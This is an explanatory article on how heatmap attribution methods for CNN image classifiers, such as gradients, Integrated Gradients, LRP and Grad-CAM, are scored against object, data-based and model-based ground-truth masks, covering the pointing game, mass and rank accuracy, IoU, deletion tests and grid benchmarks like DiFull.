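# How explanation methods for CNN image classifiers are validated against ground-truth annotations

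## Heatmap explanations, ground truth and how the two are compared

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a machine-learning model that classifies images by passing them through many layers of small, learned filters. CNNs sort photographs into object categories, and medical researchers train them to detect disease in X-rays and brain scans. A trained CNN contains millions of numerical weights, and people can't tell from reading them why the network gave an image a particular label. Attribution methods try to explain this by giving each pixel of the image a score for its part in the model's output. The scores form a heatmap when displayed as a picture, also called a saliency map or an attribution map.

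A heatmap can look convincing but misrepresent the model, so researchers test heatmaps by comparing them with a ground-truth mask, the set of pixels that a benchmark counts as the correct explanation. People may draw the mask around an object. Researchers may also build the images so that they know which pixels carry information about the class, or run experiments to find which pixels a particular model uses. The comparison is calculated in much the same way in each case, but what a good score means depends on how the mask was made.

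### From pixels to class scores

A CNN receives a colour image as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). A 224×224-pixel image, a common input size, contains 150,528 numbers. The first convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position, a filter multiplies the numbers beneath it by its weights and adds up the products. Each filter's sums form a new grid, called a feature map, with high values where the image matches the filter's pattern. Most CNNs then apply a rectified linear unit (ReLU), the function max(0, z), which replaces negative values with zero. After some layers, they also shrink the maps by pooling, for instance by keeping the largest value in each 2×2 block.

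Each later layer applies its own filters to the previous layer's feature maps. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) cites earlier findings that units in early layers respond to edges and colours, while units in later layers respond to whole objects and body parts. Later maps also record position more coarsely. In VGG-16, a 16-layer CNN used in many of these experiments, the last convolutional maps have only 14×14 cells.

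The final layers combine the feature maps into one number per class, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. If the logits are 4 for horse, 2 for cow and 0 for car, the probability of horse is 0.87. If the cow logit then falls to 0, the probability of horse rises to 0.96, although the horse logit has not changed. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses logits for this reason, and most attribution methods also explain the logit.

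Training adjusts a network's weights step by step to reduce its errors on labelled images. Many networks are trained more than once. Pre-training means training a network on one task before adapting it to another, and fine-tuning means further training some or all of its layers on the new task. In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) took a 50-layer CNN pre-trained on over a million ImageNet photographs and adapted it to chest X-rays and to pictures of pets. They first trained only a new classification layer, keeping the existing layers fixed, and then trained all the layers in much smaller steps.

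Some researchers stop after the first of those stages, so the fixed part remains a frozen backbone and only the new classification layer learns the task. *How to Probe* (Gairola, Böhle and colleagues, 2025) used frozen backbones to compare heatmaps across differently trained networks. The classification layer held less than a tenth of the parameters. Either way, a heatmap from an adapted network reflects two rounds of training, and the first may have been unrelated to the present task.

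### How attribution methods compute a heatmap

Here $x$ is the input image, $x_i$ is the value of one colour channel at one pixel, $S_c$ is the logit of class $c$, and $R_i$ is the score that a method assigns to $x_i$.

Gradient saliency is the simplest method. Simonyan and colleagues started from a linear classifier, $S_c = w \cdot x + b$, in which the size of each weight shows how much its pixel counts. A CNN is not linear, but close to any given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the partial derivatives of the logit:

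$$R_i = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

One backward pass through the network gives the derivatives of the logit with respect to all the pixel values. For colour images, Simonyan and colleagues scored each pixel by the largest absolute derivative among its three channels. A high score means that a tiny change to the pixel would move the logit a lot. Most people want to know how much the pixel contributed to the logit's actual value, which the score does not quite measure.

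Gradient heatmaps also tend to look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that much of the speckle comes from derivatives that fluctuate sharply between images no person could tell apart. Their method averages the gradient over $n$ copies of the image, each with fresh random noise $\varepsilon_k$:

$$R_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}(x+\varepsilon_k)$$

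Judging by eye, they found that noise of 10–20% of the image's value range worked well and that using more than 50 copies made little difference.

Input×Gradient multiplies the derivative by the pixel's own value:

$$R_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

In a linear model without a bias term, these products add up exactly to the logit, so each one is a true contribution. However, a pixel with value zero always scores zero. Smilkov and colleagues point out that if zero encodes black, the heatmap for a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball. The result therefore depends on how the images were scaled before training.

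Both Input×Gradient and the plain gradient fail when the logit has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a network with a single input as an example: $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. The output climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 from there on. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, so both methods assign the input no importance at all, although the input is the only thing that could have raised the output from 0 to 1. Their own method, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline image $x'$, often a black one, to the actual image:

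$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the derivative is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The integral is ½, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, the full change in output. The scores always add up to the difference between the logit at the image and the logit at the baseline, a property called completeness. Users can use completeness to check the approximated integral numerically, but not to choose a baseline. A pixel that matches the baseline scores zero, so with a black baseline the black ball again stays dark in the heatmap.

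Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) does not need derivatives. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with the output score as a quantity of "relevance" and pass it down layer by layer, keeping the total constant. Each neuron $k$ divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they sent it. If input $i$ has activation $a_i$ and a connection of weight $w_{ik}$, it receives

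$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}\,R_k$$

and its own relevance is the sum of what it receives from all the neurons it feeds. A neuron with relevance 10 whose two inputs contributed 3 and 2 hands down 6 and 4. If the inputs contributed 3 and −1, it hands down 15 and −5. The total is still 10, but the parts have grown, and they grow without limit as positive and negative contributions come closer to cancelling. Practical versions of LRP contain this in different ways. The ε-rule adds a small constant to the denominator. The α₁β₀-rule ignores negative contributions altogether, so that in the second case the first input would receive all 10. "LRP" is thus a family of methods, and two studies that report results for it may have used different rules.

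Another objection to LRP, from Sundararajan and colleagues, is that it may produce different heatmaps for two networks that differ internally but return identical outputs for every possible image. This is a serious problem if a heatmap is supposed to explain the function from image to score, but less so if the aim is to describe the computation inside one particular network.

Deconvolution and guided backpropagation are variants of the gradient that treat ReLUs differently. Deconvolution comes from *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), which used it to project feature maps back to the pixels that activate them. Simonyan and colleagues showed that it matches ordinary gradient backpropagation except at the ReLU layers. Suppose three ReLUs had inputs of 2, −1 and 3 in the forward pass, and receive signals of 4, 5 and −6 in the backward pass. The ordinary gradient passes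 a signal wherever the forward input was positive, which gives 4, 0, −6. Deconvolution passes every positive signal, regardless of the forward input, which gives 4, 5, 0. Guided backpropagation passes a signal only if both it and the forward input are positive, which gives 4, 0, 0. Discarding negative signals produces sharp, clean pictures, but the result is no longer the derivative of any particular function.

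Grad-CAM works at the last convolutional layer, where the feature maps still have a spatial layout. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, give each feature map $A^k$ a weight equal to the average gradient of the logit over its $Z$ cells, add up the weighted maps, and keep the positive part:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

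For VGG-16, the Grad-CAM heatmap has 14×14 cells. When it is stretched to the size of the input, each cell covers a block of 16×16 pixels, which is why Grad-CAM heatmaps look like soft blobs. They vary with the class, whereas Selvaraju and colleagues found that the guided-backpropagation heatmaps for "cat" and "dog" in one photograph were nearly identical. To combine fine detail with class dependence, they multiplied the two kinds of heatmap pixel by pixel and called the product Guided Grad-CAM.

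Except for Grad-CAM, these methods return three numbers per pixel, often signed, which evaluators have to reduce to one before they can score the heatmap. Taking absolute values makes sense for photographs, because a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark one produce gradients of opposite sign. But it also treats evidence against the class the same as evidence for it. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, found no agreed way of reducing the three numbers to one and tried ten.

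### Three kinds of ground truth

Suppose a CNN is trained on photographs in which every picture of a horse, and no other picture, has a photographer's watermark in the lower corner. The network learns to label horses perfectly. Erasing the watermark from a horse photograph makes the horse logit drop sharply, and pasting it onto a picture of a car makes the network label the car a horse. This raises the question of which pixels are the correct explanation for the label "horse".

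Annotation-based ground truth is a mask that people draw around the object or disease that the label names, such as the outline of a horse in an image labelled "horse". It is the easiest kind to obtain, because large photograph collections already come with boxes or outlines, and it is the only kind available in many medical datasets.

Someone who knew how the collection came about would mark both the horse and the watermark, since either is enough to predict the label. This is data-based ground truth, a mask of the pixels that carry class information. Researchers can usually draw it with confidence only for images or labels they constructed themselves. The mask shows what a model could have learned from the data, but a given model may have learned only part of it. A model may also benefit from pixels outside the mask that carry no class information themselves but help it cancel noise in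 pixels that do (statisticians call such inputs suppressor variables).

The two manipulations of the photographs support a third answer, the watermark alone. Model-based ground truth is knowledge of which pixels a particular trained model uses. Researchers obtain it through the model's design, its training, or an intervention like the erasing and pasting here. Some add watermarks to training images for this purpose. The knowledge applies only to that model. A second network trained on the same photographs without the watermarks would need a different mask, even though the horses are the same.

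Suppose one heatmap for the watermark-dependent network puts all its attribution on the horse and another puts it all on the watermark. The share of attribution inside each mask is as follows.

| Heatmap | Annotation-based mask (horse) | Data-based mask (horse and watermark) | Model-based mask (watermark) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attribution on the horse | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| All attribution on the watermark | 0 | 1 | 1 |

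The annotation-based mask ranks the wrong heatmap first, and the data-based mask cannot separate the two.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how well a heatmap agrees with what the model relied on, and plausibility is how well it agrees with what a person expects to see. In this example, the heatmap on the horse is plausible but unfaithful, and the heatmap on the watermark is faithful but implausible. Selvaraju and colleagues made a similar distinction in 2016 between the faithfulness of a visualization and its interpretability, and expected a trade-off between the two.

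Unfaithful heatmaps do harm because people want explanations most when a model has learned something it should not have. Selvaraju and colleagues fine-tuned a pre-trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. It reached only 82% accuracy on a separate test set. The Grad-CAM heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the network was mistaking several female doctors for nurses and male nurses for doctors. Men appeared in 78% of the doctor pictures, and women in 93% of the nurse pictures. After the team balanced the training images, accuracy on a more balanced test set reached 90%. A benchmark that compared the first heatmaps with outlines of stethoscopes and white coats would have given them low scores, even though they correctly showed what the network was using.

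Even in ordinary photographs, a classifier may not use the object itself. Arras and colleagues cite earlier findings that image classifiers miss a cow when it stands on a beach and report a herd of sheep in an empty green landscape. Sundararajan and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients highlighted a leaf as well as the butterfly in one photograph. The network may have used the leaf, or the method may have erred, and a box around the butterfly is not enough to tell which. They wrote that every empirical test they could think of failed to separate faults of the model, faults of the attribution method and artefacts of altering the images, so they turned to mathematical axioms instead.

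Early papers often judged explanations mainly by whether they looked plausible. Smilkov and colleagues wrote that no ground truth existed for a quantitative evaluation, so they inspected 200 images to see whether the highlights stayed on the object. They acknowledged that the speckle they were removing might accurately describe the network, because scattered pixels might matter to its decision.

A heatmap can also closely match an object's outline when the network's decision has nothing to do with that object. Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a cat and a dog so that VGG-16 classified it as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. The Grad-CAM heatmaps for the cat and dog classes still fell on the animals, which they counted as robustness. The localization is impressive, but the network now gave the cat a probability of less than one in a quadrillion, and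 the cat heatmap does not explain the "airliner" classification.

### Deletion and insertion tests

Other tests measure faithfulness without a mask. In a deletion test, the experimenter ranks the pixels by attribution, blanks out or randomizes the highest-ranked ones a few at a time, and records the class score after each step. If those pixels matter to the model, the score should fall quickly. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a good heatmap should make the score rise early. Both tests are attractive because they measure the model's own response, and Gairola and colleagues still used pixel deletion in 2025. However, a picture of a horse with 2,000 grey pixels scattered over it resembles nothing in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues warned that the score might drop only because such an image is unfamiliar to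 the network, in which case the curve reflects the effect of the damage as well as the importance of the pixels.

One proposed fix, Remove and Retrain, blanks the top-ranked pixels in every training image and trains a new network on the results, so that the network is tested on the kind of damaged images it was trained on. Arras and colleagues object that this tests the new network, while the heatmaps came from the old one. A related check uses occlusion, which *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* introduced alongside deconvolution. It covers one patch of the image at a time and records how the output changes. Selvaraju and colleagues treated occlusion maps as a faithful reference and correlated other heatmaps with them over 2,510 photographs. Grad-CAM reached a rank correlation of 0.254 and guided backpropagation 0.168, where 1 is perfect agreement, and they concluded that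 Grad-CAM was more faithful. But both correlations are low, and the occlusion maps also depend on altered images. Benchmarks with ground-truth masks avoid this problem by leaving the images unaltered.

### Scores for comparing a heatmap with a mask

Let $G$ be a ground-truth mask of $K$ pixels in an image of $N$ pixels, and let $R_p \geq 0$ be the heatmap's score at pixel $p$. Most papers use one or more of four measures.

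The pointing game, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2016, looks only at the single highest-scored pixel. If that pixel lies inside the mask, the image counts as a hit, and otherwise as a miss:

$$\text{pointing accuracy} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits}+\text{misses}}$$

Selvaraju and colleagues changed the rules of the pointing game by also counting a hit when a heatmap stayed below a threshold for a class that was absent from the picture. Under that version, Grad-CAM scored 70.58%, against 60.30% for the method of Zhang and colleagues. Scores from the two versions are not comparable.

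Relevance mass accuracy uses the whole heatmap. It is the share of total attribution that falls inside the mask:

$$\text{mass accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{p \in G} R_p}{\sum_{p} R_p}$$

When the mask is a bounding box, the same quantity is called the energy pointing game, or energy-based pointing game, which *Score-CAM* (2019) introduced. That paper tested it only on images with a single box for the target class, excluding those in which the object filled more than half the frame. The survey *Explaining What Machines See* (2025) lists both the pointing game and the energy pointing game among frequently used measures. Gairola and colleagues count only positive attribution, so the treatment of negative values again affects the result for methods with signed scores.

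Relevance rank accuracy discards the sizes of the scores and keeps their order. Take the $K$ highest-scored pixels, as many as the mask contains, and call this set $T_K$:

$$\text{rank accuracy} = \frac{|T_K \cap G|}{K}$$

Arras and colleagues proposed the mass and rank measures as a pair. A few extreme values outside the mask can greatly lower mass accuracy but barely change rank accuracy. If a pixel inside the mask scores 4 and one outside scores 2, mass accuracy is 4/6, or 0.67. Squaring both scores raises it to 16/20, or 0.80, but doesn't change the order of the pixels or the rank accuracy.

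Intersection over union (IoU) requires a yes-or-no region. The experimenter picks a threshold $t$, forms the region $B$ of all pixels with $R_p \geq t$, and divides the overlap with the mask by the area that the two cover together:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|B \cap G|}{|B \cup G|}$$

Researchers are free to choose the threshold. Selvaraju and colleagues kept the pixels above 15% of the heatmap's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected region. Because a heatmap might cover only the most distinctive part of an object, Simonyan and colleagues used a colour-segmentation program to extend the highlighted area to the rest. This is sensible for finding objects, but it is a less useful test of the heatmap because the segmentation program contributes to the result.

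Arras and colleagues criticize IoU because it favors heatmaps that fill the object, even though a classifier may rely on only part of it, such as a horse's head. They regard their own two measures as free of this fault. Mass accuracy does avoid it, since a heatmap with all its attribution on the head scores 1 against an outline of the whole horse. Rank accuracy only partly avoids it. $T_K$ and the mask have the same number of pixels, so the score reaches 1 only if the two sets are identical. A faithful heatmap for a model that relies on the head can therefore score below 1 because $T_K$ leaves out pixels on the legs.

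A small example shows how far the measures can diverge on one heatmap. An image of 10×10 pixels has a mask of 10 pixels. The highest-scored pixel lies inside the mask, as do 6 of the 10 highest-scored pixels. The heatmap contains 50 units of attribution, 20 of them inside the mask. Thresholding leaves a region of 25 pixels, which covers 8 mask pixels, so the union of region and mask has 25 + 10 − 8 = 27 pixels.

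| Measure | Calculation | Score | Random heatmap, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | top pixel inside | hit | 0.10 |
| Relevance rank accuracy | 6 / 10 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Relevance mass accuracy | 20 / 50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Intersection over union | 8 / 27 | 0.30 | about 0.08 |

The last column gives the chance level, the score a random heatmap would get on the same mask. In a random ranking, each of the top $K$ pixels falls inside the mask with probability $K/N$. On average $K \cdot K/N$ of them fall inside, and dividing by $K$ gives $K/N$, the mask's share of the image, which is 10/100 here. The chance level is the same for the pointing game and mass accuracy, because random scores don't depend on position. For IoU, it also depends on the size of the thresholded region. A random region of 25 pixels covers 2.5 mask pixels on average, which gives an IoU of roughly 2.5/32.5.

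Rank accuracy scores are hard to interpret without knowing how much of the image the mask covers, because that share is approximately the score expected by chance. In the datasets of Cedro and Chlebus, the average mask covers 29.7% of the image for pet photographs, 18.1% for X-rays of COVID-19 patients and 1.4% for X-rays showing a collapsed lung. On the pets, Integrated Gradients with an 18-layer CNN reached a rank accuracy of 0.347, about a sixth above the approximate chance level of 0.297. On the collapsed lungs, gradient saliency with a 121-layer network reached only 0.033, but this is more than double the chance level of 0.014. Neither heatmap locates its target well, and the gap between the two scores comes mostly from the size of the masks.

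Beating chance is also easy. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, and Arras and colleagues cite an earlier result that pointing at the centre of every image already does well at the pointing game. Highlighting edges can also raise a score, because objects have outlines. Smilkov and colleagues noticed that methods that multiply by the input can copy edges from the photograph into the heatmap even where the gradients contain none. A stricter comparison is therefore an edge-filter baseline, a heatmap that an edge detector makes from the image without using the model. An attribution method that cannot outscore this baseline on a given mask has not shown, on that mask, that its heatmaps contain any information about the network.

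## Object annotations and image grids built from photographs

The earliest benchmarks for heatmaps used annotations from PASCAL VOC and MS COCO, two photograph collections made for object detection in which every object of certain categories has a box or an outline around it. Researchers still publish benchmarks of this kind in 2026, with finer masks and many more attribution methods. The main objection has changed little. The annotation marks where the object is, but the classifier may have used something else.

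### The pointing game and early localization tests

Zhang and colleagues devised the pointing game to test their own attribution method, excitation backpropagation. Excitation backpropagation passes a score down from the class output, and each neuron divides its share among the inputs that reach it through positive weights, in proportion to activation times weight. Activations are never negative after a ReLU, so this is the same split as in the α₁β₀-rule of LRP. A contrastive version also computes a heatmap for the opposite of the class. For the class "elephant", for example, it reverses the signs of the weights into the elephant output to get a "not elephant" heatmap, then subtracts this from the elephant heatmap to cancel out whatever supports both.

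They ran the game on 4,952 VOC photographs with boxes and 40,137 COCO photographs with outlines. For each photograph, they generated a heatmap for a category that was present, even if the network would not have recognized the object. They counted points up to 15 pixels outside the object as hits because some heatmaps were only seven cells across. They also reported results for a difficult subset, in which the object fills less than a quarter of the picture and at least one other category is present. The percentages below are for GoogLeNet, a CNN of the time.

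| Heatmap | VOC, all | VOC, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 69.5 | 42.6 | 27.7 | 19.4 |
| Deconvolution | 74.3 | 49.4 | 35.7 | 27.9 |
| LRP | 72.8 | 50.2 | 40.2 | 32.7 |
| Gradient | 79.3 | 61.4 | 42.6 | 36.3 |
| Excitation backpropagation | 79.3 | 60.4 | 43.6 | 37.1 |
| Contrastive version | 85.1 | 72.3 | 53.8 | 48.3 |

Always pointing at the centre of the image, which ignores both the picture's content and the network, scores 69.5% on VOC. LRP scored slightly lower, at 68.1%, with a smaller network. The difficult subset and COCO are much better tests.

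Which method did better also depended on the scoring rule. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues thresholded each heatmap, drew a box around the remaining area, and compared it with the annotated box. Here the contrastive version did worse, failing on 57.0% of ImageNet photographs, against 38.7% for the plain version. It tends to highlight only the most distinctive part of an object, which is enough for a hit in the pointing game but gives a box that fits the whole object poorly.

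Drawing boxes from heatmaps had meanwhile become a research field called weakly supervised object localization, which aims to locate objects using a network trained only on image labels. The standard method was class activation mapping (CAM), the forerunner of Grad-CAM. Within a few years, reported accuracy on a collection of bird photographs rose from CAM's 49.4% to 62.3%. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) argued that this progress was illusory. The newer methods had more settings to tune, most importantly the threshold that turns a heatmap into a box, and their developers had tuned them on annotated images, in some cases on the test set itself. Choe and colleagues tuned every method on the same small set of annotated images and scored each at its best threshold. None of the five newer methods improved much on CAM, and all of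 them scored below a simple baseline that trained a localization model directly on the annotated images (ten per class on ImageNet).

Measures without a threshold avoid only part of this problem. Zhang and colleagues, for example, tried several layers on held-out annotated images to choose which one to read their heatmaps from.

### ImageNet benchmarks in 2026

ImageNet-S adds pixel-level outlines to photographs from ImageNet, the collection on which most public classifiers were trained. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 attribution methods on eight networks, using 1,000 ImageNet-S images. Only the 50-layer ResNet-50 is a plain CNN; the others are vision transformers or hybrids. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches that exchange information through a mechanism called attention, so distant parts of the image can interact early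 in the network.

They first ran the pointing game using the box around each outline. The boxes covered 59% of the image on average, and a random point scored 0.61. On ResNet-50, eight of the eleven applicable methods scored at least 0.92, which leaves very little room to tell them apart. They then computed relevance mass accuracy against the outlines themselves, which cover only 18% of the image. In the table below, VarGrad is similar to SmoothGrad but takes the variance rather than the mean of the gradients over noisy copies of the image. Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM that weights each position separately.

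| Heatmap for ResNet-50 | Pointing game, box | Mass accuracy, outline |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| Gradient | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| VarGrad | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.58 |

A method can therefore get a nearly perfect pointing score while 42% of its attribution lies off the object. No method scored above 0.60 on any of the eight networks. Switching from boxes to outlines also changed the ranking. Grad-CAM had looked dominant with boxes, but VarGrad tied or beat it on five networks with outlines.

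The ranking of methods on one network was a poor guide to their ranking on another. The average rank correlation between two networks was 0.35, and it fell to 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, a transformer whose form of attention takes less computation. On that transformer, Grad-CAM pointed inside the box only 55% of the time, less often than a random point. A ranking established on CNNs is therefore weak evidence about transformers. The benchmark included only one CNN, so it does not test how well rankings carry over between CNNs.

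### Whether localization and perturbation scores agree

If object masks were a good stand-in for what a classifier uses, methods that score well on them should also do well in deletion and insertion tests. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) provides results for checking this. It reports that Integrated Gradients does not improve when a generative model supplies the path from baseline to image, based on scores for fifteen methods on nine measures: five based on altering pixels, three on localization, and one on whether the heatmap changes with the class. The last measure compares the heatmap for the true class with one for a random other class, and a similarity of 1 means the two are the same.

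The table gives some of their results for ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with bounding boxes. Deletion and insertion are areas under the class-probability curve, with lower scores better for deletion and higher scores better for insertion. Expected Gaussian IG, their own method, averages Integrated Gradients over 16 baselines of random noise.

| Method | Rank accuracy | Deletion | Insertion | Similarity between classes |
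|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.743 | 0.134 | 0.126 | 0.955 |
| Expected Gaussian IG | 0.709 | 0.040 | 0.271 | 0.305 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.688 | 0.191 | 0.202 | 0.873 |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 0.656 | 0.123 | 0.126 | 0.489 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.641 | 0.086 | 0.105 | 0.541 |

Guided backpropagation had the best rank accuracy in the comparison and the second-worst deletion score. Its heatmap is almost the same whichever class it explains. Kavak and Wachinger conclude that it behaves like a detector of edges and foreground objects, which is enough to do well on object masks. On their pet photographs, which are annotated with outlines instead of boxes, Guided Grad-CAM came first on all three localization measures and last on deletion.

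These are extreme cases, though. Across all sixteen configurations in their ImageNet results for ResNet-50, the rank correlation between rank accuracy and deletion is 0.36. Leaving out guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM raises it to 0.69, although this may overstate the agreement because several of the remaining methods are closely related. Expected Gaussian IG did well on both kinds of test, ranking first on seven of the nine measures when results were averaged over all the datasets and both networks.

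Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, found a similar pattern for eight gradient and path methods on ResNet-50, using ImageNet-S outlines. Their mask scores correlate at about 0.7 with each of their three perturbation scores, but the best method still varies by test. Integrated Decision Gradients, which emphasizes the part of the path where the logit changes fastest, had the highest mass accuracy at 0.61. Blur-IG, whose path runs from a blurred image to the sharp one, did best on the combined insertion and deletion test when pixels were ranked by the magnitude of their scores. When only positive scores counted, Murphy and Shrestha's own method, Reveal-IG, did best, with 0.23 against 0.10 for the runner-up.

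Localization and perturbation scores agree roughly on which gradient and path methods are weak, much less on which is best, and hardly at all on methods that trace outlines. Where they disagree, the perturbation score isn't necessarily right. In Kavak and Wachinger's ImageNet results, Guided Grad-CAM ranked last on one perturbation score, deletion, but third on another, insertion. Nishankar and colleagues used a standard measure, faithfulness correlation, which blanks random sets of pixels and checks whether the fall in the output matches the sum of those pixels' scores. Its averages all lay between −0.07 and 0.09, and the differences between methods were no larger than expected by chance.

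### Why a low score is ambiguous

The objection to scoring heatmaps against object masks is that a low score alone doesn't show whether the attribution method is faulty or the classifier relies on the object's surroundings. Annotators mark where the object is, but the classifier is trained only on labels, without these masks, and can learn any pattern that predicts the label. It need not use the whole object or ignore everything else. If it relies on the surroundings, a faithful heatmap must place attribution outside the mask, which lowers the score. If it relies on the object, a faulty attribution method may lower the score by the same amount.

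In the first pointing game, Zhang and colleagues found that their network's heatmap for "sink" highlighted the faucet, and its heatmap for "skis" highlighted the ski poles. They attributed this to objects that often appear together in photographs. The pointing game counts both heatmaps as misses, even though they may have correctly shown what the network relied on.

Choe and colleagues stated the same idea as a small theorem. Suppose every patch of a photograph is one of a few kinds, such as duck's head, duck's feet, water or sky, and a perfect classifier knows the exact probability of the label "duck" given each kind. Scoring patches by that probability and applying a threshold recovers the duck's outline only if every part of the duck is at least as strong a sign of the label as every part of the background. Ducks' feet are usually under water. If the probability of "duck" is 0.95 given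 a head, 0.7 given water and 0.5 given feet, any threshold low enough to include the feet also includes the water. The heatmap then fails to match the mask, even though both the heatmap and the classifier are correct. Choe and colleagues suggest adding pictures of ducks with visible feet and pictures of water without ducks to the data.

It may also be unclear what it means for a network to use the background. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (Shu, 2026) reconstructed images from the last feature maps of four CNNs, separately for the maps that count towards the predicted class and the maps that count against it. On bird and pet photographs, both reconstructions contained a lot of background. When Shu added them together, much of the background cancelled and the animal stood out. This suggests that background counts both for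 and against the predicted class, with little net effect. The evidence is indirect because the reconstructions pass through correction layers that Shu trained to reproduce the whole image, and this training may favour background.

When a benchmark uses object masks to compare several explanation methods on one network, differences in score must come from the methods, because the network is the same for all of them. But these differences don't establish which method is better. If ResNet-50 draws a third of its evidence from the surroundings, a heatmap with 60% of its attribution on the object is more accurate than one with 95%, yet the one with 95% scores higher against the mask. The ranking is reliable only if the network relies almost entirely on the object, which is part of what the heatmaps were meant to determine.

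Grad-CAM heatmaps for ResNet-50 are too coarse to follow an object's outline. The network's last feature maps have 7×7 cells for a standard input, so each heatmap cell covers 32×32 pixels. Some of the 42% of Grad-CAM's attribution that fell outside the ImageNet-S outlines could reflect the network's real use of context and some could be blur from the low resolution, and the benchmark can't separate the two.

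### The grid pointing game

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021), in *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications*, avoided the need for object outlines by tiling photographs of different classes into a square grid. They passed the whole grid through the network and computed a heatmap for one class at a time. The ground-truth mask is the entire cell containing that class's photograph, and the score is relevance mass accuracy for that cell, counting only positive attribution. Because all cells are the same size, the chance level for a grid of $n \times n$ cells is $1/n^2$, or about 0.11 for a 3×3 grid, regardless of the object's size or position in the photograph. Gairola and colleagues later used this score to compare pre-trained backbones.

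The grid addresses much of the objection. A heatmap's score doesn't drop if the network recognizes ducks by the water around them or by the head alone, because the water and the head are in the same cell. Attribution only has to be in the right photograph. This makes the test coarse, because a heatmap that spreads evenly over the right cell gets a perfect score.

The grid test also assumes that the evidence for a class comes only from its own cell. Many CNNs average their last feature maps over the whole image before classifying, so the duck logit for a grid is roughly the average of nine cell scores, and all nine photographs affect it. Suppose the duck's cell adds 18 units to the sum, a photograph of a swan on a lake adds 3 because of the water, and the other seven add nothing or subtract. A heatmap that showed these contributions faithfully would score 18/21, or 0.86, and lose 0.14 even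 though it is correct. Choosing photographs that the network classifies confidently, as Böhle and colleagues did, strengthens the main cell but can't rule out contributions from the others. The plain gradient can score even lower, because changing a pixel in the swan's cell can move the duck logit about as much as changing one in the duck's cell. A score near chance may therefore accurately reflect the network's sensitivity. The grid is also an unfamiliar kind of image, with hard seams and nine subjects, so the network may process a photograph in it somewhat differently than it would process the photograph alone.

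### DiFull and DiPart

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, removed the assumption about other cells by changing the network. They gave each cell of the grid its own classification output, which receives features from that cell only. In the "fully disconnected" version, DiFull, the convolutional layers also process each cell separately, so no path leads from the swan's pixels to the output for the duck's cell. Attributing that output to the swan's pixels is therefore an error, whatever the network has learned about ducks and water. This ground truth is model-based because it follows from the network's wiring.

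In DiPart (short for "partially disconnected"), the convolutional layers run across the whole grid as usual, and only the connections from the last feature maps to the outputs are cut. This keeps the network closer to its normal form, but a filter near a seam takes in pixels from both sides, so neighbouring cells can still have some influence. DiPart relies on this influence being small.

For many methods, the DiFull score can be derived mathematically. If a pixel can't affect an output, the derivative of that output with respect to the pixel is zero for every image. Gradient saliency, SmoothGrad, Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients therefore assign zero attribution to the disconnected cells and score 1. Occlusion also scores 1 if each patch stays within one cell, because covering a disconnected cell doesn't change the output.

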